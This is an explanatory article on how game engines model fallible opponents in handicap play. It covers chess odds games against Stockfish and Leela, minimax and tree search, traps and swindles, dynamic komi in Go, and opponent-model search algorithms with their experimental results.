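# Opponent modeling and exploitative play in games started at a disadvantage

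## Odds games, chess engines and the assumption of a perfect opponent

In an odds game of chess, the stronger side starts with a handicap, usually a missing piece. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, a casual player, reports losing only one of ten games against Stockfish 14, an engine far stronger than any human, when it played without its queen. LeelaQueenOdds, a bot built on the engine Leela Chess Zero, also starts without its queen, yet a human needs nearly the strength of an International Master to break even with it in fast games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Much of the difference comes from how each program models the opponent's replies.

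### Handicaps and ratings

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people often played chess for money, and a master who gave odds of a knight or a rook could still find amateurs willing to bet. Players graded amateurs by the handicap they needed, so a "rook player" could compete with a master who started without a rook. The custom faded partly because chess writers came to analyse every position on the assumption of best play by both sides, and on that assumption a game that begins a rook down is hardly worth playing. Odds came back with computers, since no human now has a realistic chance against a leading engine on level terms.

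The common handicaps today are a knight, a rook or a queen, with steps in between such as two knights or "queen for knight", where the stronger side gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight. Beginners learn to count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the Leela odds bots on home computers, argues that these values apply to the endgame and are misleading at the start of play. Counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, Kaufman puts a missing knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. The low figure for the rook fits what titotal noticed when playing a rook ahead. The extra rook stays in its corner through the opening and becomes useful mostly late in the game, if the advantage lasts that long.

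To say how large a gap in skill a handicap makes up for, chess players use the Elo rating. It is a number that moves up or down with a player's results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player stands D points above the other, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 200 points this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76, or 76 points from a hundred games. The table that FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses for official ratings also gives 0.76 for a lead of 200. For a lead of 400 it gives 0.92, compared with 0.91 from the formula. International Masters mostly have FIDE ratings in the 2400s, and grandmasters 2500 or more. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100, against 3549 for Stockfish 14, and the formula gives the weaker player about one chance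 in 1.3 million across that gap. That figure is too extreme to take literally (FIDE's table rounds to certainty above 735 points), but it shows roughly how large an advantage the missing queen had to outweigh.

The formula also works in reverse, turning a score into a rating difference, and most published results of the odds bots depend on this. In November 2025 Leela's rook-odds bot played 31 slow games against a strong field at the Jerusalem chess club, whose members' ratings averaged 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 out of 31, or 71 per cent. That corresponds to a lead of about 155 rating points, hence the performance rating of 2321 that Leela Chess Zero reported. This rating describes the engine with its handicap, at that speed of play and within one pool of players. For more than 400 blitz games at queen-for-knight odds, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*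 (2026) gave the bot's performance as about 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's.

A given piece also has no fixed value in rating points. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman put a knight at around 1,000 points when the player who receives it is near International Master level. In Kaufman's own games with students, a player rated 2400 giving a knight broke even with players rated about 1800, so the knight was worth about 600 points. Among eight-year-olds it might be worth 50. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so an extra one at the start has little effect on the result. The handicap's value depends on how well the player who receives it can use it, and it is lower against a stronger opponent who provokes more accidents.

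### How an engine chooses a move

The standard account of computer chess goes back to Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Because chess has no chance or hidden information, every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black if both sides play perfectly. This result is the position's minimax value. In principle, a machine could find it by listing every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 continuations from the starting position, too many to list. A practical program searches a limited number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function (a formula that adds up factors such as material, mobility and pawn structure), and works backwards from those scores.

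Shannon illustrated the procedure with a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. In the table below, the worst outcomes for White's three moves (+1, −7 and −6) are Shannon's, and the other scores are illustrative. Higher scores favour White.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +8 | +8 | −7 |
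| C | −6 | −2 | +2 | −6 |

Black chooses after White and wants the lowest number. Move A therefore leads to +1, move B to −7 and move C to −6, so White plays A. This is the minimax rule, which takes the minimum over the opponent's replies and then the maximum over one's own moves. In a deeper search, the program alternates the two operations at successive levels of the tree.

Stockfish does this with many refinements, the most important being alpha-beta pruning. Once a single reply shows that a move is worse than one already examined, the program stops looking at that move. In the table, A guarantees +1, so the first reply to B, at −7, is enough to discard B. The program never examines the two replies that would have given White +8. In ordinary chess this saves time without changing the chosen move, but for a player who is already losing, those two replies may be the most interesting ones.

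Minimax search makes its assumption about the opponent when it takes the minimum. At each of the opponent's turns, it assumes the reply that the engine's own evaluation function rates worst for the engine, after looking ahead with the engine's own speed and depth. The imagined opponent is therefore a second copy of the engine, with the same blind spots, rather than a perfect player. For a human amateur, or even a grandmaster, the difference between the two is slight.

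DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), replaces the handwritten evaluation with a neural network that has two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each legal move. The value estimates the result of the game from the current position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine of the same design.

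Around the network runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The program walks down from the current position, move by move, until it arrives at a position that it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the path. Then it starts another walk from the top. Each walk normally adds one node, meaning one examined position, and for this reason node counts serve as a measure of how much a program has searched. At each step of a walk, the program takes the move with the highest total in a formula that Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, sets out in the course of adapting the method to odds chess:

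Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the earlier walks through this move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 2. The favourite move has an average value of 0.2, a policy probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 × 10 / 81, or about 0.32. Another move has an average of 0.1, a probability of 0.1 and only 4 visits. Its total is 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.5, so the next walk follows that move. If further visits to it find nothing good, its second term shrinks and the favourite has the higher total again. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

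This selectivity makes up for a large difference in speed. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and lost none.

The search still assumes an equal opponent, even though its formula contains no minimum. At the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so visits accumulate on the replies that are best for the opponent. The network reflects the same assumption because AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. Its policy estimates how often AlphaZero would choose a given reply, and its value estimates how the game would end if AlphaZero played both sides. As Silver and colleagues point out, the search averages over the positions below a move, whereas alpha-beta takes the extreme. A poor reply that receives a few visits therefore has some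 influence on the average, but that influence shrinks as the search grows and the better replies receive more of the visits. Joshi describes self-play with this search as games in which each side assumes that both search optimally.

### Equilibrium play and best response

Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, give the usual defence of this assumption, which is that you should suppose your opponent is at least as clever as you are because, if she is not, "you can only do better". This is correct as a claim about the guaranteed result, since a weaker opponent cannot push White below the +1 that move A secures. However, a different move might earn more against her.

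If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who chooses each option at random with probability one third will average 0 against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and the pair of strategies is called an equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value that each side can secure on average by choosing among its options with the right probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors that value is 0.

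Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so always choosing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always choosing rock earns 0, and always choosing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. The uniform mix is safe, but it still earns 0 because it doesn't exploit the opponent's preference for rock. Always playing paper gives up that safety, since an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

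Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses the same game to explain the odd style of the Leela odds bots. The parallel is good, except that equilibrium play in chess does profit from mistakes, unlike the uniform mix. Both players see everything in chess, so they don't need to randomise, and equilibrium play means choosing a move in each position that keeps the minimax value. Shannon noted that a machine with a perfect evaluation function would never let a won position slip and would capitalise on any error by the opponent. A blunder gives the machine a better position, and it keeps the gain by continuing to choose the best move against perfect play. But this method gives it no reason to prefer a position in which the opponent is likely to blunder over one in which the right reply is obvious.

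Two terms mark the difference in what follows. Sound play means choosing the move that is best against the best possible reply. Exploitative play means choosing the move that is best against the replies this opponent is likely to make. Exploitative play needs an opponent model, a rule or network that gives the probability of each move the opponent may make. Write v(a, b) for the score after one's own move a and the reply b, and p(b | a) for the probability that the model assigns to that reply:

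- sound play picks the a with the largest minimum of v(a, b) over all replies b;
- exploitative play picks the a with the largest sum of p(b | a) · v(a, b) over all replies b.

An engine's usual search is roughly the special case of opponent modeling in which the model gives all its probability to the strongest reply. In a position shown on Lichess, the Leela bot, playing Black, retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, although this makes its position objectively worse. A player of Leela's own strength would probably punish the move, but against humans, keeping more pieces on the board often helps later.

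In the table above, an opponent who picks replies at random gives White an average of 2 after move A and 3 after move B, so B is the exploitative choice, although A is the sound one. This ranking depends on the opponent model. If the opponent finds the strongest reply half the time and otherwise picks evenly between the other two, A averages 1.75 and B only 0.5, so A is also the exploitative choice.

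## Why sound play wastes its chances in a lost position

A player in a lost position can still hope for a mistake, but sound play gives no guidance on how to make one more likely. If a loss scores −1, a draw 0 and a win +1, every move in a lost position has a minimum value of −1, because the opponent has at least one reply that keeps the win. Sound play means choosing a move with the largest minimum value. Since all the moves tie, any legal move qualifies, even one that loses another piece.

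Suppose White is in a lost position and has two moves, A and B, each with ten possible replies. All ten replies to A keep Black's win, but only one reply to B does, and the other nine let White draw. Both moves have a minimax value of −1. Against an opponent who picks replies at random, A averages −1 and B averages −0.1. Against one who finds the winning reply to B four times out of five, B averages −0.8. B is therefore never worse than A, and it is better against any opponent who sometimes misses the winning reply.

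In other positions, caution makes sense. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a self-taught chess engine, explains that almost all engines assume the opponent will play perfectly, as far as the engine's own ability allows, because counting on mistakes is risky. If the opponent doesn't make the mistake, the player ends up with less than sound play would have secured. In a lost position, sound play secures only a loss, so a gamble can't lower the guaranteed result. A bad gamble can still make the opponent's task easier and reduce the chance of avoiding the loss.

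Jansen (1992) concluded in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* that a player can do better than the minimax value only if the opponent makes a mistake, so any strategy for doing better contains, explicitly or implicitly, some model of where the opponent is likely to go wrong. Such strategies had been proposed earlier. In *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, Reibman and Ballard found that in some situations an alternative to minimax gained at least as much as searching one half-move deeper.

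The same indifference affects how researchers count errors. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) studies endings with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out every minimax value. It counts a move as an error only if the move worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, so a player in a lost position can't make an error, however little resistance their moves offer.

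Drawn positions have the same problem, since every move that keeps the draw has the value 0. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) discusses a position in which AlphaZero, as Black, prefers a pawn move that leads to an immediate draw. A chess player commented that other moves also held the draw without risk and would have left White with a difficult defence. "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play", the player said.

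### How engines choose between losing moves

An engine usually breaks the tie between losing moves in one of two ways. If its search has found a forced mate against it, it chooses the move that delays the mate longest. Otherwise it follows its evaluation function, which still scores being five pawns behind above being seven behind. Both methods make some sense, because a longer game leaves more time for an opponent to blunder and a smaller deficit takes fewer blunders to make up. But neither measures how hard it is for the opponent to find the next good move.

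One player who tried to practise won endings against Stockfish found that its king would often run across the board, because this delayed mate the longest. The rest of its position then lacked the king's support, and a human with little idea of how to win found the win easy. Jansen mentions a similar fault in older programs, which sometimes gave up material for no apparent reason. Their search had found a mate against them, and they gave up the material to postpone it, although their opponents could not possibly have found the mate.

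The problem remains even with perfect information. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played two games against Belle, a program that had a table of the best moves for every position with king and queen against king and rook. Browne had the queen and a theoretical win in 31 moves, but the game would be drawn if 50 moves passed without a capture. He drew the first game, studied the ending thoroughly, and won the second on the 50th move.

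Four times in that second game, Belle had a choice of moves that its table rated as equally good, and it apparently picked at random. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, estimated Browne's skill from the moves he played, on a scale from random to perfect play, and calculated which of Belle's options would have delayed such a player longer. Belle picked the harder option only once. The better choices were worth about 0.3 of a move, which might have been enough for a second draw, since Browne had no moves to spare. At move 10, one rook move was harder for a weak player and another was harder for a strong one, so no fixed rule for breaking ties would have been right against every opponent.

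Jansen went further in the same ending and let a program choose slightly inferior moves, up to four moves short of the longest resistance, if it predicted that they would cause trouble. Its opponents in the first series of games were four people and a chess computer. They wasted an average of 0.99 moves per turn against a program that made only optimal moves, and 1.36 against the new program. However, subtracting the new program's own concessions reduced the second figure to 0.94, so they roughly cancelled the benefit of making the task harder.

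Ordinary engine evaluations also don't measure how hard a position is for people to play. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, collected 1,661 common Lichess opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. After adjusting for the players' ratings, human results still favour White in some of these positions and Black in others, typically by about two percentage points. The side that does worse also spends longer thinking.

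To check that this wasn't chance, Park measured the imbalance in two groups of accounts that didn't overlap. The imbalance in one group predicted the imbalance in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean that it carried over in full and 0 that it was noise. The effect is small, and the study can't show that the positions themselves cause it, because players who choose an opening may simply know it well. Still, human players evidently find one side easier in positions that the engine rates as equal.

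### titotal's games against Stockfish

titotal set up the odds games in Lichess's board editor by removing pieces from the engine's side, then chose the site's strongest computer opponent, level 8. This was Stockfish 14, searching to a depth of 22 with one second of calculation per move. The human player had ratings of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in slower games on Lichess, which an online converter turned into about 1100 on FIDE's scale.

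The table gives the results, starting with the largest handicap. The last column applies the Elo formula to the scores, taking the human's rating as 1100.

| Stockfish's handicap | Games | Human's results | Stockfish's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 1 loss, about 9 wins | about 700 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses | about 1100 |
| Rook | about 50 | first draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | about 1700 |
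| Knight | a few | all losses | too high to calculate |

These figures are rough because they come from one person, who was still learning to play odds games and stopped the rook games soon after winning one. Four games with two bishops are too few to distinguish an even match from a fairly one-sided one. But the difference between queen odds and rook odds is too large to be due to luck.

At queen odds, titotal won by avoiding obvious blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the beginners' count, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, a 30 per cent advantage. Once all the knights and bishops have been exchanged, the count is 27 against 18, a 50 per cent advantage, and Stockfish has few pieces left with which to create threats. The human still lost several pawns or a whole piece in some games, but the extra queen was enough to win.

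A player who is behind and hopes for mistakes would normally avoid such exchanges. Programmers knew this long before the Leela bots. According to Jansen, the developers of strong programs such as Deep Thought, a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, adjusted them to be less likely to trade pieces and more likely to reach complicated positions. These adjustments amount to a crude opponent model, since they are based on the assumption that the opponent handles complications worse than the program does.

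The rook games show how much sound play can do without an opponent model. Starting a rook down is surely enough to lose against perfect play, yet Stockfish won nearly all of them. The human made small mistakes without any encouragement, Stockfish kept what it gained from each, and by the time the human's extra rook came into play, little of the lead was usually left.

In one of these games, titotal had a rook against a knight, plus an extra pawn. Moving the rook one square up or down would have allowed a knight fork, an attack on king and rook at once. titotal saw this and moved the rook elsewhere, but a knight check then drove the king to a square where a bishop could fork it and the rook. Only one rook move would have kept the advantage. Stockfish doesn't aim for positions that are hard for humans, but strong moves often create them.

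So an engine can still win from a lost position, even though minimax doesn't distinguish among losing moves. Its evaluation function still favours active pieces and a smaller deficit, which is enough if the opponent's unforced mistakes add up to more than the handicap before the exchanges run out. The mistakes of a player rated about 1100 were evidently enough to offset a rook but not a queen. The two-bishop result falls between the other two, as does the handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* gives approximate values for odds games of 4.6 for a rook, 7 for a pair of bishops and 9 for a queen.

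### A missing opponent model or a poor evaluation

Readers of the experiment objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for it. One of their two reasons was that it has no model of its opponent's flaws, so it never tries a move that only an amateur would answer badly. Similarly, titotal had suggested that a grandmaster might do better than the engine in these games by deliberately choosing positions the other player would find difficult.

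The other objection was that Stockfish's evaluation comes from ordinary chess. Its developers fit it to normal positions and test each change in normal games, in which neither side starts without its queen. Positions with a missing queen do appear in the engine's search whenever it examines a move that would lose the queen, but there the evaluation only has to be accurate enough to reject the move. It can do that without correctly ranking two such positions by the chances they offer.

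Leela's developers saw this second fault in their own engine. Leela Chess Zero describes early tests in which networks trained on ordinary chess played odds games with contempt, a setting that makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Even with this setting, the networks evaluated positions poorly, and their play became rapidly worse as the handicap grew. They played especially badly without the bishops, because they seemed to "hallucinate" the missing pieces back onto the board and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence creates.

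Leela Chess Zero then trained a network specially for odds games, using games in which White, the side with the missing pieces, was the stronger player. This network played better, particularly with several pieces missing, and no longer needed the contempt setting. But it had become familiar with unusual positions and with a weaker opponent at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show how much each fault had mattered.

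Grandmasters who give up their queen provide some evidence for the other cause. Aman Hambleton gave up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game and still climbed to about 2100 on Chess.com, by complicating the position, refusing exchanges and letting opponents run short of time. Hambleton calculates far less than Stockfish but is much better at judging what human players find difficult. The comparison is loose because the games were fast, he got a pawn for the queen, and the opponent's king usually ended up on an awkward square.

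Telling the two causes apart would require changing one part of an engine at a time. One version would keep the ordinary evaluation but search on the assumption that the opponent replies as humans do. Another would keep the ordinary search but use an evaluation trained on odds positions in which both sides play equally well. Both would play the same opponents at the same handicaps. The first version should recover most of the lost strength if the main cause is the missing opponent model, and the second should if the main cause is unfamiliar positions.

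The second version may well disappoint at large handicaps. In games between equally strong players, the side without a queen almost always loses, so a network trained on those games will give nearly every such position a value close to −1. Better training removes errors such as the imaginary bishops, but it also brings the network's values closer to the minimax value, which is the same for every losing move, so the network becomes less able to distinguish between them. The opponent model does have an effect of its own. At queen odds and 20,000 nodes per move, Joshi raised the score against a fixed opponent from 25 to 82 per cent by changing only how the search chose the opponent's replies.

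Giving the engine more time to think doesn't test either explanation well. titotal also tried queen odds against the deeper search of Lichess's analysis board and still won easily. This counts slightly against the second explanation, because deeper search should make up for some defects in an evaluation. But a search that expects perfect replies could fail for either reason.

### Go programs and dynamic komi

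Go programs had a version of this problem years earlier. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones, usually up to nine, so the stronger player begins well behind on points.

Before they adopted neural networks, the leading Go programs judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves. They recorded each simulated game as a win or a loss and preferred the move with the highest share of wins. This worked well in close games. With a large lead or deficit, the programs' choices became unstable and unreasonable because the differences in win rate between moves were too small to distinguish from random variation (Baudiš, 2011).

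Suppose a program simulates 1,000 games after each of two moves. In an even position, it might win 55 per cent after the better move and 50 per cent after the other. The gap of 5 points is more than twice the random error in the comparison, which is about 2.2 points. If the program is far behind, it might win 1.4 per cent after the better move and 1.0 per cent after the other. The gap is then 0.4 points and the random error about 0.5, so the program could easily prefer the wrong move.

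The few simulations it won were also misleading. They tended to be games in which the simulated opponent overlooked something obvious, so the program would choose a threat that any real opponent could see and answer. In a sense, its opponent model was a player who moved almost at random. A strong human who gives a large handicap usually plays patiently and catches up gradually as the other side makes mistakes.

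Dynamic komi makes a program play more like this. Komi is the number of points, commonly 7.5 in an even game, that White receives because Black moves first. A program with dynamic komi changes this number only when scoring its simulations, so the real score stays the same. If it is 40 points behind, it can add 40 imaginary points to its score. About half the simulations then count as wins, and a move that gains five real points noticeably raises that share. The program's target is now to lose by less than 40. As the opponent's mistakes reduce the deficit, the program adds fewer imaginary points, which makes the target harder.

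Pachi, the program on which Baudiš tested the method, had two main ways of choosing the number of imaginary points. The simpler one started with about 7 points for each handicap stone and reduced the total steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, that meant 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100. The other adjusted the number during the search, adding a point if the share of simulated wins fell below 45 per cent and removing one if it rose above 50 per cent. Near the end of the game, Pachi stopped taking imaginary points so that it could detect a hopeless position and resign.

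When Pachi played White and gave a weak setting of GNU Go a handicap of one to six stones, the fixed schedule didn't help, but the adaptive method won more games. A plausible reason is that a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how quickly the opponent is losing points. The adaptive method responds to the opponent's mistakes after they happen but doesn't try to predict them.

A Go program can maximise its average final margin instead of its chance of winning. Programmers mostly avoided this because such a program may choose a small chance of a huge win over a near-certain win by half a point. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) found a way to aim for high scores within the design AlphaGo introduced. On the small 9 by 9 board, their programs played at a superhuman level and could recover from very severe disadvantages against weak opponents.

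Neither method models what a particular opponent finds difficult. Both give the program a margin to improve, so it can again rank losing moves, much as counting material did for Stockfish at rook odds, but the program still relies on the opponent to make enough mistakes. According to *handicap 29 prize*, Martin Müller gave 29 stones to Many Faces of Go, the leading program of the year, in 1998 and won by 6 points, which shows how many mistakes a human could already exploit. The same page credits dynamic komi with enabling later programs to handle handicaps, and offers 1,000 euros for a program that could repeat Müller's win against the 1998 version.

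## What a trap is and how a program can search for one

A trap is meant to cause a mistake, whereas dynamic komi helps a Go program profit from mistakes that the opponent makes without encouragement. When a chess player escapes from a lost position by setting a trap, it is called a swindle. *The Complete Chess Swindler* (Smerdon, 2020), written by an Australian grandmaster, treats swindling as a skill that players can train. It separates games in which the opponent simply blundered from games in which the losing side set up a position that encouraged the blunder.

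If the opponent answers a trap with the right reply, called the refutation, the player who set the trap is worse off than after the best ordinary move. If the opponent misses the refutation, the player is better off. If s is the score of the best ordinary move, r is the trap's score when refuted, and m is its score when not refuted, then r < s < m. The player risks losing s − r for a chance to gain m − s.

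A bluff in poker works because the opponent can't see the bluffer's cards or work them out by calculation. In chess both players see the whole position, so an opponent who calculates far enough will find the refutation of a trap. To bluff in chess, a player has to use something other than the moves, such as a show of despair. At a tournament in 2017, Smerdon saw Yi Liu sitting with head in hands in a position that offered a good chance of a swindle, and briefly suspected an act. But Liu really was in despair, and resigned without trying the swindle.

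A move that merely complicates the game makes errors more likely on both sides, but the player has no particular wrong reply in mind. Deep Thought's tendency to avoid exchanging pieces is an example. A sound move can also happen to be hard to answer, in which case r equals s and the player loses nothing if the opponent replies correctly.

All moves in a lost position have the same minimax value, but a refuted trap can still make the opponent's task easier. The values s, r and m reflect this only if they are expected results against this opponent.

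### When a trap pays

Suppose a player who has given odds expects to score 0.05 points from a quiet move, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. A trap would score 0.01 if refuted and 0.60 if missed. Sound play looks at the worst case, 0.01, and chooses the quiet move. Exploitative play averages the two outcomes, using the opponent model's probabilities. If the model gives a 30 per cent chance that the opponent misses the refutation, the trap is worth

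0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.187

This is almost four times as much as the quiet move gives. In general, a trap is better than the quiet move if the chance of a miss exceeds (s − r) / (m − r). Here that threshold is 0.04 / 0.59, or about 6.8 per cent.

The estimate of 30 per cent could therefore be far too high without changing the right choice. If the opponent misses the refutation only 10 per cent of the time, the trap still earns 0.069. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the trap earns 0.0395, about a hundredth of a point less than the quiet move. The opposite error loses more, because a player who believes the rate is 5 per cent when it is 30 will choose the quiet move and forgo 0.137 points.

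In an even game there is less room for error in estimating how often the opponent will miss the trap. Suppose a quiet move scores 0.50, and the trap scores 0.30 if the opponent refutes it and 0.80 if the opponent misses it. The trap is then better only if the opponent misses it more than 40 per cent of the time. At an estimated miss rate of 45 per cent it looks worth 0.525, but if the true rate is 35 per cent it is worth only 0.475, so an error of ten percentage points leads the player to choose the worse move. A large deficit lowers the threshold because the player has little left to lose.

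The other numbers are estimates too. If the odds-giver would get only 0.30 instead of 0.60 when the opponent misses the refutation, the threshold doubles to about 14 per cent. A player choosing between two traps also needs to know which one the opponent is more likely to fall for, even if both are clearly better than the quiet move.

To look further ahead, a program takes the average value at each of the opponent's turns and the maximum at each of its own. Ballard (1983) had already studied search trees with chance nodes, where probability decides what comes next, and gave each chance node the weighted average of the values below it. If two equally likely continuations score 2 and −4, the node scores −1. Averaging makes the search slower, because an average also depends on replies that alpha-beta would skip.

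### Early models of a fallible opponent

The earliest attempt reviewed in *Searching with Opponent Models* (Donkers, 2003) dates from 1970, when Slagle and Dixon gave a position a bonus if the player to move had several good moves instead of just one. In kalah, a game of sowing and capturing stones, their program beat an ordinary minimax program by an average of 0.21 stones. Letting minimax search one half-move further than its opponent gave an advantage of 1.61 stones. The searches were only two half-moves deep, but the comparison shows that an opponent model has to compete with a deeper search, which could use the same computing time.

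Reibman and Ballard assumed that the opponent ranks the replies correctly but doesn't always choose the best one. The opponent chooses the kth-best reply with a probability proportional to (1 − P)^(k−1), where P measures the opponent's strength. At P = 1 the opponent always finds the best reply, and as P approaches 0 the choice becomes random. With three replies and P = 0.5, the probabilities are 57, 29 and 14 per cent.

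Applying this to the table of White's moves in the first section gives move A an average of 1.6 and move B −0.6, so White should still choose the sound move A. Changing only P, the number for the opponent's strength, to 0.1 makes the probabilities 37, 33 and 30 per cent and puts B ahead by 2.5 to 1.9, so White should then gamble on B.

Donkers finds two faults in this model. First, it ignores how difficult the position is, so it gives a refutation the same probability whether that move is an obvious recapture or a quiet move that only makes sense five moves later. This is a serious defect for finding traps. Second, in deeper searches, the scores that determine the ranking already include the opponent's expected later mistakes, so the model describes an opponent who foresees their own errors and takes them into account, but still makes them. As far as Donkers knew, nobody had used the method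 in a practical game program.

Jansen's program for the ending of queen against rook made small concessions to cause its opponent trouble. It estimated the probability of each reply from chess rules of thumb and from how far the reply would set back the win. A second program made no concessions and chose, among the moves that resisted longest, the one that left the opponent with the smallest share of correct replies. Only the first program set traps by the definition above.

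Jansen also worked out that such speculation can help only if the program's predictions are fairly accurate. The opponent also has to make some mistakes, but not too many, because the program doesn't need a trap against someone who goes wrong after almost any move.

### Opponent-model search

Carmel and Markovitch (1994) point out in _The M* Algorithm_ that minimax programs play the same way against a novice as against an expert. Two groups, theirs in Haifa and that of Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues in Maastricht, had independently arrived at the same remedy in 1993, opponent-model search. It models a specific opponent rather than a general tendency to err, and assumes that this opponent runs an ordinary minimax search but evaluates positions differently from the program. At each of the opponent's turns, the program predicts this opponent's reply, then scores the result with its own evaluation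 function.

Suppose move A is worth 7 to the program. Move B has two replies, which the program scores at 8 and 6. Under minimax, the program assumes the opponent will choose the second reply, so it values B at 6 and chooses A. But the opponent's evaluation function scores the same replies at 6 and 7. The opponent prefers the lower score and will choose the first reply, so B is worth 8 to the program. If the program's model of the opponent is wrong and the opponent chooses the second reply, the program gets 6. Iida and colleagues call the difference between 8 and 7 the possible gain, and the difference between 7 and 6 the risk.

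Carmel and Markovitch noted that such an opponent may underrate a good reply and so overlook it, or overrate a bad reply and be drawn to it. They also suggested using the method in lost positions.

Carmel and Markovitch's algorithm, M*, allows the modelled opponent to have a model of the program, which can contain a further model of the opponent, and so on. This search takes a lot of computation because ordinary pruning no longer works. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (1996) shows that a program can still prune safely if the two sides' evaluation functions never differ by more than a fixed amount. However, an opponent whose judgement is always close to the program's own also offers less to exploit.

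In their checkers games, the program beat ordinary minimax when it had a correct model of its opponent, and the benefit grew as the opponent's search became shallower or its evaluation worse. A wrong model could harm the program's play. According to Donkers, the benefit shrank when both sides could examine more positions. Other researchers used Othello to test the special case in which both sides evaluate positions alike but the opponent searches less deeply. The improvement over minimax was at most 4 per cent, and the samples were too small to rule out chance.

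### How a model can make play worse

Opponent-model search relies on a single predicted reply. If the opponent plays something else, the program may end up in a position that minimax would have avoided. This can happen even if the program has the opponent's exact evaluation function. When both sides search six half-moves ahead, the program's own move takes up the first of its six, so it predicts the reply by searching only five half-moves from the opponent's turn. The opponent then searches six and may choose differently.

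Donkers found a less obvious danger in errors of the program's own evaluation. Suppose the program greatly overrates a position. Under minimax, the program assumes that the opponent overrates it too and will avoid it, so the error usually does little damage. But if the program uses an opponent model that rates the position more accurately, it predicts that the opponent will allow it. The program then plays for that position and ends up in a bad one. In Donkers's illustration, it expects a score of 9 and gets 2, when it could have had 6.

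This error probably explains the results in lines of action, a board game in which each side tries to connect all its pieces. A program with a neural-network evaluation played two 60-game matches against one that judged positions mostly by how close its pieces were to the centre. The neural-network program won 42–18 using ordinary search five half-moves deep, but lost 14–46 using opponent-model search to the same depth with perfect knowledge of the opponent's evaluation.

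To remove this source of error, Donkers returned to the two queen-against-rook positions from Browne's games with Belle. The defender had a table of perfect evaluations and a model of its opponent, the chess program Crafty, which played without the table. In the first position, games lasted 37.4 moves on average with ordinary optimal defence and up to 42.2 with the model. In the second, they lasted 40.3 with ordinary defence, and the model shortened them at most settings. But Crafty's first move and the reply were always the same in each position, and after them the two positions were mirror images of each other. The opposite results are therefore weak evidence about the model's value. As the program speculated further ahead, it predicted longer and longer delays, but the games didn't get steadily longer.

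The largest tests used bao, an East African game of sowing and capturing. Five programs with different evaluation functions played one another. The table shows their combined results as the side called South, over 2,000 games for each method. North always used ordinary search to a depth of six half-moves.

| South's method | Games won by South |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, depth 6 | 49% |
| Opponent model, depth 6 | 50% |
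| Opponent model, depth 6, better prediction of replies | 53% |
| Opponent model, only to choose between moves that minimax rates equal | 54% |
| Opponent model, depth 8 | 60% |
| Ordinary search, depth 8 | 63% |
| Opponent model, depth 8, better prediction of replies | 68% |

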